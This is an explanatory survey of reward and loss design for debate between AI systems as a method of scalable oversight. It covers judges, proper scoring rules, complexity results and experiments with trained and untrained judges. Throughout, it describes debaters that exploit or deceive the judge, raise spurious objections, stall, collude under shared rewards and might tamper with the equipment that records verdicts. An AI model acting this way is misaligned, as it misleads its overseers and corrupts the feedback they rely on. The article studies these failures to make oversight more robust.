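# Loss Functions for Debate Between AI Systems: Learned Judges and Verification

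## What a loss function for debate has to specify

Debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a judge decides which of them won. Both systems learn from the verdict, which is expressed as a number. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. Someone who cannot tell whether a long answer is correct may still be able to follow two capable opponents to the point on which they disagree, and decide that point. But a system can win an argument while being wrong, so what it learns depends on whether the number measures winning or being right.

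### Losses and rewards

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, which are its many numerical settings, in small steps. A loss function computes a number for how bad the network's output was, and each step changes the parameters in a direction meant to lower that number. A reward is a loss with the sign reversed, so training raises it. Debate mostly relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a reward, and the update makes the well-rewarded attempts more probable. The update uses no other information about what the trainers wanted, so if a wrong answer receives a high reward, wrong answers of that sort become more common.

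Chess has such a number, because every finished game is a win, a loss or a draw, and a program can tell which. A mathematics problem with a known answer is nearly as simple. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, called the ground truth, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training a model on such rewards is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) count the ability to build automatically checked training tasks among the core drivers of recent progress in AI.

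An open-ended argument has no final score. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many decisions with several plausible choices each, and some unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. No program can score the result, and an expert would struggle to score it.

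Debate turns such a task into something like a game by adding an opponent and a judge to declare a winner. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that few problems are two-player games by default, so trainers have to impose that form. Irving and colleagues made the reverse comparison, describing AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself, as a debate system whose judge is the rules of the game. The analogy is helpful but limited because a person or a language model, unlike the rules of Go, can pick the wrong winner.

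### Training by debate and answering by discussion

The debaters are the systems that argue. In many designs, one debater is a proposer that gives an answer, and the other is a critic that responds to it, usually by attacking it. The judge is the person or model whose verdict sets the debaters' rewards. The debaters are commonly copies of one model, or one model playing both roles. Researchers call this self-play, and it means that the opponent gets better at arguing as the model does.

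The debate can be dropped after training. Irving and colleagues noted that at test time it is enough to take the opening answers and stop. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe the same practice in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about experiments at Google DeepMind. They keep the proposer's first response and discard the rest, which served only to make the training signal accurate.

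In the literature on language models, "debate" also refers to a procedure in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes this from debate before a judge. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) attributes the accuracy of such discussions to the vote and to the critique between rounds, with gains that shrink as the models' answers become more alike. Researchers also train models for these discussions, but the reward doesn't depend on persuading anyone. *MADA-RL* (2026), for example, rewards the critic for answering correctly where the other models on average fail. This kind of reward can't be used where the trainers don't already know the right answer.

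Human judges are slow, and training needs verdicts on enormous numbers of attempts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A language model therefore usually replaces the human judge. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), language models' verdicts now supply rewards for reinforcement learning well beyond debate. Reinforcement learning that uses an AI model's judgement as the reward is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Debate before a model judge fits that definition, but papers on debate tend to reserve the term for the simpler set-up in which the judge reads one answer and no opponent replies.

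That simpler set-up is one baseline for debate. The more common one is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer to the judge without an opponent. How the consultant's side is chosen affects the comparison. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) assigned their consultant the correct side half of the time. Elasky and colleagues let theirs defend the answer it had produced, reasoning that a consultant forced to argue for something it would not endorse is a weak baseline and makes debate look better by comparison.

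All of these set-ups can fail through judge exploitation, which some papers call judge hacking. This happens when a debater earns more reward by exploiting the judge's errors, without giving better answers. A proposer may learn to make a wrong solution look finished, and a critic may learn to cast doubt on a correct one.

### The debaters' reward, the judge's loss and the outside measure

Suppose A and B defend opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and the judge reads their debate and assigns A's answer a probability of 0.75. The simplest rule gives A a reward of 0.75 and B a reward of 0.25. Common practice is close to this. Arnesen and colleagues used the judge's expected confidence in a debater's side as the reward for a speech. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled the judge eight times, so six votes for the proposer gave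 the same split. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a theoretical paper, uses the same kind of rule, with rewards equal to the probability that the judge accepts and one minus that probability. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum and has the same incentives as a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose someone knows the correct answer and wants to train the judge. A standard loss function for this is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer. If A is right, the loss is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29. If B is right, it is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39.

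| | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward to A | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Reward to B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Judge's log loss | 0.29 | 1.39 |

The debaters' rewards are the same in both columns. Only the last row depends on the truth, and the debaters have no access to that row. If the trainers update the judge on it, a judge that wrongly favoured A will tend to give arguments like A's a lower probability in later debates, and the correction will start to affect the debaters' rewards then. If the trainers freeze the judge, meaning that they do not update it while the debaters train, the truth can affect those rewards only through what the judge had already learned.

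Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a judge minimizes its average loss by reporting the probability it actually holds. Suppose A is right in three out of four debates like this one. Reporting 0.75 then gives the judge an average loss of 0.56, compared with 0.65 for reporting 0.9 and 0.69 for reporting 0.5. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the reported probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is also proper. Rewarding the judge with the probability it placed on the correct answer is not, because in this example its average reward would keep growing as its report rose to 1, and training would push it to report certainty. The debaters' reward can still be the judge's raw probability, because debaters don't report probabilities themselves.

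Neither the debaters' reward nor the judge's loss shows whether the method works. In a constant-sum game, the average reward over the two sides stays at 0.5 throughout training, however the arguments change. Researchers therefore need a measure from outside the game. Arnesen and colleagues tracked win rate, which measures how well a debater meets its training objective, separately from how often the judge picked the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues looked mainly at whether the proposer's final answers were correct, and also at how well the judge's verdicts correlated with correctness. The judge's accuracy and the proposer's accuracy can move in opposite directions. Kenton and colleagues cite a concurrent training experiment in which the proposer's answers improved while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Whether that counts as success depends on whether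 one plans to use only the proposer or to rely on the judge's verdicts as well.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagine a protocol in which a model chooses an answer freely and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly choose truthfully (Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems), so this judge would be accurate without providing any oversight. The paper proposes instead to measure how much more reward a model gets for arguing for the true answer than for the false one. For two identical debaters who speak simultaneously, this measure is equivalent to a score for the judge, so the objection applies mostly to comparisons between debate and consultancy. The objection is still useful, because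 training responds to the difference in reward between true and false answers.

### What can tie the reward to truth

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) formally separates the debaters' losses from mistakes. Over a series of debates, the proposer's loss is the number of times the judge's verdict differs from the proposed answer, and the critic's loss is the number of times the two agree. The number of mistakes is the number of times the proposed answer differs from the true answer, which the debaters never observe.

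They then construct a case in which the proposer makes many mistakes but incurs little loss, even though the judge is sound. The debate repeats the same yes-or-no question every round. The proposer picks an answer and one of two arguments, and the critic picks one of two replies. One argument is decisive, meaning the judge returns the true answer whatever the critic replies, while the other leaves the verdict to the critic's reply. The proposer chooses at random at the start and keeps any combination that has not yet lost. One time in four it starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If the critic's reply favours that answer, the proposer wins, changes nothing, and is wrong in every later round. Over 1,000 rounds the expected number of mistakes is at least 250, while the proposer's expected loss is at most 1.5.

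The judge was not at fault here, because the critic had a winning reply and didn't use it. Lechner and colleagues attribute this to the criterion for a good critic, which is to minimise worst-case loss. In the worst case, the proposer gives a correct and irrefutable argument every round, so every critic always loses and the criterion gives no reason to prefer one reply to another. They propose minimising regret instead, which counts losses only in rounds that the critic could have won. This reduces the expected number of mistakes in the example to at most 1.5. A critic that learned by trial and error to win individual debates would probably find the winning reply anyway, so the result is more informative about this worst-case criterion than about what happens in practice. It does show that a competent judge is not enough, because the critic must also be skilled enough to use that competence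 and have enough incentive from its own reward to do so.

The choice of judge matters at least as much. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no additional training, debate little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges started from a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. If their verdicts after the debate had been used as training rewards, about four in ten would still have gone to the wrong side. Results for model judges were mixed. Without any induced prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Elasky and colleagues observe that endorsing a wrong answer is worse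 than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

How much can be done about a judge's errors depends on the question under debate. A program can check the answers to some questions, such as whether code passes its tests. Such a program is a verifier, which is any judge, whether a trained model or a program, that scores whether a solution or proof is correct. But a program may also check the wrong thing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) documents an automatic scorer that gave invented records 0.987 out of 1, the same score it gave correct ones, because it checked the form of a submission and never compared the values with the truth.

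Other questions have no such program, but people have worked out and labelled their answers in advance. Arnesen and colleagues, for example, used multiple-choice questions about short stories. Researchers can use these labels to train a judge and to measure the result, as long as people can supply them.

On other questions, competent judges disagree because the answer depends on taste or on how to weigh one value against another. The log loss then has no correct label to score a verdict against. Trainers can use a panel's majority opinion as the label, but a verdict of 0.75 then predicts how many people would agree, not the probability that A is right. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which announced the original proposal, listed value-laden questions among those still to be tested. Many practical tasks involve more than one kind of question. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example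 of code, which should pass its tests and also be maintainable, though only the tests can be checked automatically.

Experimenters mostly choose questions with known answers, hide the answers from the debaters, and use them afterwards to evaluate the training. This is sensible and probably unavoidable, but most of the evidence therefore comes from questions where, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, one would ordinarily train on the answers directly.

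A loss function for debate therefore has to specify who is rewarded for what, and what ties that reward to truth. The 0.75 rule specifies only the first, by rewarding each debater for the judge's confidence in its side. Whether that reward tracks truth depends on the judge's competence and on the opponent's ability to make use of it.

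## The 2018 debate game: the judge's verdict as the reward

In Irving and colleagues' game, the reward depends only on which debater the judge names as the winner, so each debater learns to raise its own chance of winning. Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate began as a variant of a scheme by Christiano for breaking complex questions into easier ones that a language model could answer honestly.

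### The rules and the payoff

Both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads them and picks the winner. Irving and colleagues suggested giving a human judge an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." They also proposed training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most debates. This model can be weaker than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Trainers can check its verdicts by showing the same debates to a person.

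If p is the probability that the judge picks debater A, A's loss is −p and B's is −(1 − p). A looks for the strategy that keeps p highest when B replies as well as possible, and B looks for the strategy that keeps p lowest when A does the same. A's side of this is a minimax objective:

max over A's strategies of (min over B's strategies of p)

The debaters are at a Nash equilibrium when neither can raise its expected reward by changing only its own strategy. Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the same expected reward, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* points out, so "optimal play" has a definite meaning here.

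Irving and colleagues linked this objective to truth by hypothesizing that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater that lies to a competent judge in front of a strong opponent will usually lose, and honesty becomes the best strategy. They present the hypothesis as an empirical claim, which may be true for some questions and judges and false for others.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Debater A says Alaska and debater B says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali until A points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. B replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than comparing every destination, and a debater that abandons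 its line loses. If A had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, B should have won, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. A short debate can therefore stand in for a very large number of possible arguments, provided that each debater made its strongest statement at every turn.

### What a limited judge can decide

To make this precise, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. This is the usual standard for feasible computation. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If a model gives it a proposed solution, it can answer the questions in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, as in sudoku. If two opponents argue in front of it for a polynomial number of turns and play optimally, it can answer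 any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

The proof treats a debate as a formula with alternating choices. Take "there is an x such that for every y, (x or y) and (x or not y)", where x and y can each be true or false. The proposer claims that the formula is true and chooses x. The critic sees that choice and picks y, trying to make the formula false. The judge only has to insert the two values and work out the result. The proposer's rewards are:

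| | Critic picks y true | Critic picks y false |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer picks x true | 1 | 1 |
| Proposer picks x false | 0 | 0 |

If x is true, both brackets hold whatever the critic does. If x is false, one bracket holds only if y is true and the other only if y is false, so the proposer loses. The proposer can guarantee a reward of 1 by making x true, so the claim is correct.

If the formula is instead "(x or y) and (not x or not y)", it is true only when x and y differ. The critic can win every time by copying the proposer's choice, so the claim is false. But if the critic picked y at random, the false claim would win half the time. The judge makes no mistake in either case. It checks one combination of values, and it would still check only one if the formula had 100 variables and about 10³⁰ combinations, leaving the debaters to account for all the others.

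Irving and colleagues also describe how to debate a count of prime numbers. Suppose the proposer claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. It has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. The true counts are four below 8 and two from 8 to 15, so at least one of its numbers is false. If it claims four and three, the critic points to the upper half, and the proposer has to split that half the same way. After four splits, the proposer is claiming that a single number is prime when it isn't, perhaps 15, and the judge can check that. Doubling the range adds only one more split. The judge only has to add small numbers and test one number for primality.

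The theorem shows that a suitable judge exists for each problem in PSPACE, not that a given judge can settle all of them. Trainers have to work with the judges they have, and Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy. They list several ways people may fall short as judges. People tend to assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and many real questions require weighing several lines of evidence, but a debate follows only one. The method of splitting also fails for simulations that involve chance, because a dishonest debater could pick random outcomes that make each step look plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely.

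*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* works out what optimal play produces when the judge is fixed and has limited patience. In its model, the world consists of many features, and each debater truthfully reveals one feature per turn. The judge updates its belief correctly on what it sees, but doesn't allow for the debaters having selected the evidence. Each debater's reward is larger the closer the judge's final belief is to its own answer and the further it is from the opponent's:

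A's reward = |belief − B's answer| − |belief − A's answer|

If each debater has N turns and the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal everything relevant alone, and optimal play gives the truth. With N + 1 relevant features, optimal play can fail to give the truth. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of three features are present, each feature is as likely to be present as absent, and each debater has two turns. The true answer is yes, so A answers 1. B answers 0.5 and reveals only irrelevant features. A can reveal two of the three features, but the answer still depends on the third, so the judge's belief stays at 0.5. A's reward is then −0.5 and B's is 0.5. Optimal play therefore leads both debaters to answer 0.5, although the correct answer is always 0 or 1.

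The model also reproduces stalling, in which a debater raises misleading points that each take several turns to explain away. The paper suggests checking whether swapping the order of speaking changes the rewards. If they change a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. A small change doesn't show that the debate is good, however. In the three-feature example, the belief is 0.5 whoever speaks last, so the test would miss the error.

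### The experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, and the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. The judge was a neural network trained in advance on labelled images in which all but a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels were hidden. When tested on random pixels, the version trained with six visible pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and the version trained with four did so 48.2% of the time. Guessing would give 10%.

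The experimenters assigned one debater to defend the true digit and the other to lie. In the main version, both announced their digits at the start and then took turns revealing one nonzero pixel each, up to a total of six or four. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them. The judge network then scored every digit, and the debater whose announced digit had the higher score won. For each image, the experimenters ran the game against all nine possible lies and counted the honest debater as successful only if none of the lies won. In a harder version, the liar announced nothing and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

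| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, lie announced | Honest wins, lie not announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The abstract compares the second column with the third, and by that measure debate turned a mediocre judge into a good one. The last column is a fairer comparison with random pixels, because in both cases a single set of pixels has to make the true digit outscore all nine others. When the liar announces its digit, the honest debater can pick different pixels against each lie. With four pixels, this commitment accounted for most of the improvement. When the liar had not committed to a digit and the honest debater moved first, honesty won only 51.0% of the time. Irving and colleagues consider the version with announced lies more faithful to their proposal, in which debaters state their answers before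 arguing. That is reasonable, but the result then depends on holding debaters to their stated answers, which is easier with ten digits than with free text.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. An honest debater therefore could not refute a claim of 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

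The debaters in this experiment were not trained. A search program chose each move by trying out 10,000 continuations and consulting the judge on how they ended. The experiment therefore tested how near-optimal play affects a fixed judge, but not whether training would produce such play. The judge was a classifier that had already been trained with a loss function based on the correct labels. The experimenters used the labels again to decide which debater was honest. They kept the judge frozen during the games because training it alongside the debaters would have required the correct answers at a stage when debate is supposed to work without them. Even so, the judge could use the pixels as evidence only because it had seen thousands of labelled digits.

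They also built a website where people could play a similar game. Two human debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each revealed one pixel. In informal play, they found it extremely difficult to lie, but left formal tests to later work. Arnesen and colleagues have since trained debaters on text by self-play.

### Can a judge follow the instruction?

Unlike a classifier trained on labels, a human judge needs instructions. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, abramdemski (2020) doubted that "the most useful true thing" or any of the obvious alternatives would work as the instruction. The instruction has to make honesty the best strategy and give useful feedback while the debaters are still bad at debating. A person also has to be able to follow it in good faith, both early and late in training.

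The post's example is a judge who can add only two numbers and has to decide the sum of a long list. The debaters ought to play as in the prime-counting game, claiming sums for each half and challenging the half that is wrong. If the judge simply favours whichever answer seems more likely to be true, they have little reason to do so early in training. Both debaters lie and make mistakes so often that claims about half the list, and objections to those claims, are weak evidence, so neither debater gains much by breaking the sum down. Late in training, the judge has learned that the debater who answers first is usually right. The second debater has to give a different answer and is therefore probably lying, so the judge discounts the objections that had kept the first debater honest.

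Under a stricter rule, the first debater to say something recognisably false would lose. abramdemski imagines one debater who answers 92 and offers no support. The other answers 91 and gives 50 and 41 as the sums of the list's two halves. The debater who answered 92 calls this a lie and declines to elaborate. The judge can't add up the list, and every further claim gives the opponent something to attack, so the safest course under this rule is to say as little as possible.

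Christiano replied that the judge should consider how much debate remains. If nobody challenges a statement while N turns are left, the judge should assume that the debater could have defended it for N turns. If no turns are left, the judge makes a best guess. A debater that justifies its sum and goes unchallenged then beats one that gives no justification. Under OpenAI's rules at the end of 2019, a disagreement about a sub-claim started a shorter debate about it, and the result of that debate alone decided the winner. OpenAI's researchers were refining such rules in experiments with paid contractors. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* credits a colleague with inspiring cross-examination, which makes inconsistencies in a debater's claims easier to expose.

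Christiano's rule gives debaters a reason to justify themselves, but the judge's assumption is correct only if the debaters are already good at spotting indefensible statements. Christiano acknowledged that the assumption would be wrong at the start of training, and said the open research question was what a judge may infer from a defensible answer. abramdemski remained sceptical that debate would catch flaws too deep in a chain of argument to reach in the turns available. Obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate, are a problem for the assumption even when both debaters are capable.

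Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, defended having the judge give an honest opinion. If the judge assigns the two answers probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being correct, the debaters receive p₁ − p₂ and p₂ − p₁. To make up for weak feedback early on, trainers could start from models that had already learned from human debates. Kosoy also had in mind yes-or-no questions with assigned sides, where the judge can't infer who is right from the order of speaking. abramdemski agreed that this greatly reduced the problem. But with assigned sides one debater has to defend the false answer, so no equilibrium has both debaters being truthful, and the remaining question is whether false answers usually lose. Many later experiments took this form, which gives up the original hope that debaters free to choose their answers would both choose the truth.

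### Why the debaters must not share a reward

*AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* argues that making the payoff less hostile would very likely break the method. Such a payoff might reward both sides for reaching a good answer, or penalise both for leaving the listener confused. Colleagues trying to solve a problem would probably prefer it.

In the post's example, B notices a fatal flaw in A's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise B's chance of winning by 5%, but would also carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. To work this out, suppose that a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, that the debaters are otherwise evenly matched, and that B wins 55% of the time if it mentions the flaw and the judge isn't confused. The expected rewards are then:

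| | Confused judge means a draw, 0.5 each | Confused judge means both lose |
|---|---|---|
| B keeps quiet | A 0.500, B 0.500 | A 0.500, B 0.500 |
| B points out the flaw | A 0.455, B 0.545 | A 0.405, B 0.495 |

If confusion counts as a draw, the rewards always add up to 1 and B does better by speaking. If both lose when the judge is confused, the rewards add up to only 0.9 when B speaks, and B does better by 0.005 if it keeps quiet. A also prefers B's silence, so the judge never hears about a fatal flaw. Training responds even to average differences this small when they are consistent.

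A shared bonus gives each debater a reason not to expose the other, because both earn more when both answers look good. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* compares this to a pact in which neither side tells on the other. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because trainers have no independent way to recognise honesty. Trainers rely on each debater to expose the other's lies, and debaters with a joint reward could agree on a consistent set of lies. Zero-sum rewards also rule out deals across debates, since a debater who does a favour loses exactly what the other gains.

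Opposite rewards do not guarantee opposite goals, however. A commenter on *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* pointed out that trained models may come to pursue things that only accompanied the reward during training. If two debaters learn to pursue different things, they may both want some outcome, such as tampering with the equipment that records the verdict. Debaters with opposed goals but different beliefs could also cooperate, much as two people with different expectations can agree on a bet. The post's author replied that the first problem arises for any advanced AI system and needs its own solution, and that using copies of one model removes most of the second. This reply is reasonable, but it limits the zero-sum argument to debaters that are trying only to win the verdict.

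When only winning counts, a debater that is behind has a reason to gamble, for example by trying to confuse the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could instead give A any score from −1 to 1 and B the negative of that score, which keeps the game zero-sum. A would then have no reason to take a gamble that lowered its expected score, but the judge would have to supply more information than a choice of winner.

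### Can training reach optimal play?

No training run produces optimal play on open-ended questions. Irving and colleagues describe how self-play could cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest and, along the way, to expose lies. Once there are no more lies to expose, they lose this skill, and one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. The first version of AlphaGo used such a pool and later versions did without one, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle at the optimum.

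Some of that theory exists for repeated games. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) measure learning by regret, the extra reward a player would have earned over T rounds by using the best single action in every round. If both players of a zero-sum game keep their average regret close to zero, their combined record of play approaches an equilibrium. This does not guarantee that the last version of the model, which trainers would normally keep, plays well on its own.

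Language is difficult because there are so many possible actions. A response of n binary symbols can take N = 2ⁿ forms, and standard methods need computation that grows with N. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the player has an oracle, a procedure that returns the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. This is not enough, because an earlier result they cite shows that an efficient learner with such an oracle can still have regret of order √N. For n = 200 that is about 10³⁰, far more than the number of debates anyone could run, so the bound guarantees nothing.

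A smooth oracle adds a random amount to each action's total past reward before choosing the best one, which makes the player harder to predict and exploit. Regret then grows only as √(T ln N). With n = 200 and a million rounds, the average regret is about 0.01 per round, ignoring constant factors, when rewards range from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues also give a new algorithm that achieves the same rate for a second kind of regret, but the ordinary kind is enough for zero-sum games.

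These bounds count each call to the oracle as a single step. For debate, that step would mean finding the best reply among all possible sentences. A model trained by reinforcement learning finds replies that beat its earlier ones, but they may not be the best available. The theory therefore shows that a vast number of actions is not by itself an obstacle to learning, but it assumes that the oracle can do the hardest part, which is finding the best reply.

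Chen and colleagues tested the benefit of noise on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge. Only the debaters could see the passage. After each round, they received the judge's probability for each answer as feedback. The researchers added noise to this feedback, made the debaters' choice of words more random, or did both. Doing both led to a higher share of correct verdicts than using no noise (p = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence, because only one of the three variants passed the usual significance threshold, and part of the change came from the judge abstaining less often. The researchers also didn't update any model, so the experiment tested how noise affects individual debates, not whether repeated training approaches an equilibrium.

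Debaters that are close to optimal might still be dishonest. Irving and colleagues hoped that such debaters would miss some arguments without trying to mislead, but called this hope far from a solid argument. They expected the outcome to depend heavily on the judge, especially on how much the judge values a better argument compared with having flaws pointed out.

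## Judges trained on questions with known answers

Irving and colleagues' game takes the judge as given, but in 2023 researchers at New York University and the AI company Anthropic proposed training the judge as well. They would have models debate questions whose answers the researchers already knew, adjust the judge until its verdicts matched those answers, and use the judge's confidence as the debaters' reward. A judge that learned to tell good arguments from bad ones might also be accurate on questions nobody could answer in advance.

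### Anthropic's 2023 agenda

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes the proposal and the first training runs. Two copies of a model defend assigned answers to a two-option question. The judge reads the whole exchange instead of deciding one disputed step, and no rules prescribe how the debaters argue. The debaters are supposed to develop good habits as they learn what persuades the judge and the judge learns what kinds of argument go with correct answers.

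The judge may also leave a debate undecided. Samuel Bowman, one of the researchers behind the agenda, says in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that a judge should report 50% if the debater who argued better still did not make a complete case. Bowman would accept many undecided debates so that confident verdicts are right. As a result, the method can't answer a question whose simplest complete argument is too complicated for any judge, though Irving and colleagues had hoped to answer such questions.

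The training runs used QuALITY, a dataset of difficult multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story. The judge could read only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which a program checked against the text. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. If p is the judge's probability for A's answer, the losses are:

judge's loss = −ln p if A is right, −ln(1 − p) if B is right

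A's loss = −ln(p / (1 − p))

B's loss = ln(p / (1 − p))

The judge is trained with ordinary log loss, and the correct answer is used only there. Radhakrishnan defined the debaters' reward as the difference between the judge's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. With two options, that difference equals the logarithm of the odds. If the judge assigns A's answer a probability of 0.75, A receives 1.10 and B receives −1.10. At 0.5, both receive 0. The reward has no upper limit. Moving the judge from 0.50 to 0.59 adds 0.36 to A's reward, while moving it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.40. Debaters therefore gain most by making a confident judge more certain, which is a drawback if the judge tends to be overconfident.

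Radhakrishnan trained the models on 1,586 questions and tested them on 500 others. After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same answers but shown only the question and the two options, stayed at about 67%. The main judge had therefore learned to make better use of the arguments. The debaters also improved, by 100 Elo points according to Bowman. In this rating system from chess, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. But for any given version of the judge, stronger debaters did not clearly lead to more accurate verdicts. Most of the measured gain seems to have come from the labelled answers rather than from competition between the debaters. Training without labels would have to rely on that competition.

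### Hidden stories and assigned sides

In a related experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most from New York University's debate team, to serve as debaters and judges on QuALITY questions. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave that debater's answer.

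These debaters' scores don't add up to a constant, as they do under the log-odds reward. They total −2 when the judge's probability is 0.5 and about −2.42 when it is 0.75, so two debaters acting together would prefer an undecided judge. That probably mattered little among people competing on leaderboards, but models trained on such scores could learn to exploit it.

When people argued, judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued, they did so in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference. GPT-4 quoted the story much less than people did and often repeated itself. It also deceived judges less often, persuading them of the wrong answer in 13% of the consultancies where it argued for one, compared with 40% for human consultants. Debate's advantage over consultancy thus depends partly on how well the consultant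 can deceive. Under the scoring rule, a judge who stopped immediately and reported 50% would have scored −1, better than the average in every format except debate between people (−0.89).

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debate had a clear advantage over consultancy with model debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive, which imitates the effect of training without changing the debater. Model judges were right in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies, and human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Greater persuasiveness made verdicts more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy.

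Much of the judges' accuracy came from the quotations. Model judges became less accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote. They were most accurate when the debaters could only quote, so on balance the free-text arguments helped whichever debater had the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations a debater could invent a different story.

When the judge can't see the story, debaters can easily help by supplying the missing facts in a short quotation. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps a judge who has the same information as the debaters but less ability. Their nine tasks included mathematics, logic and science questions with nothing hidden, and they trained no models. Debate beat consultancy throughout. It was clearly better than letting the judge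 answer alone only on the tasks with a hidden text, and a judge who could read the text did better still. On written questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change. Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, did worse with debate than alone.

Some evidence from outside reading comprehension is positive. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates raised people's accuracy in judging factual claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a consultant fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

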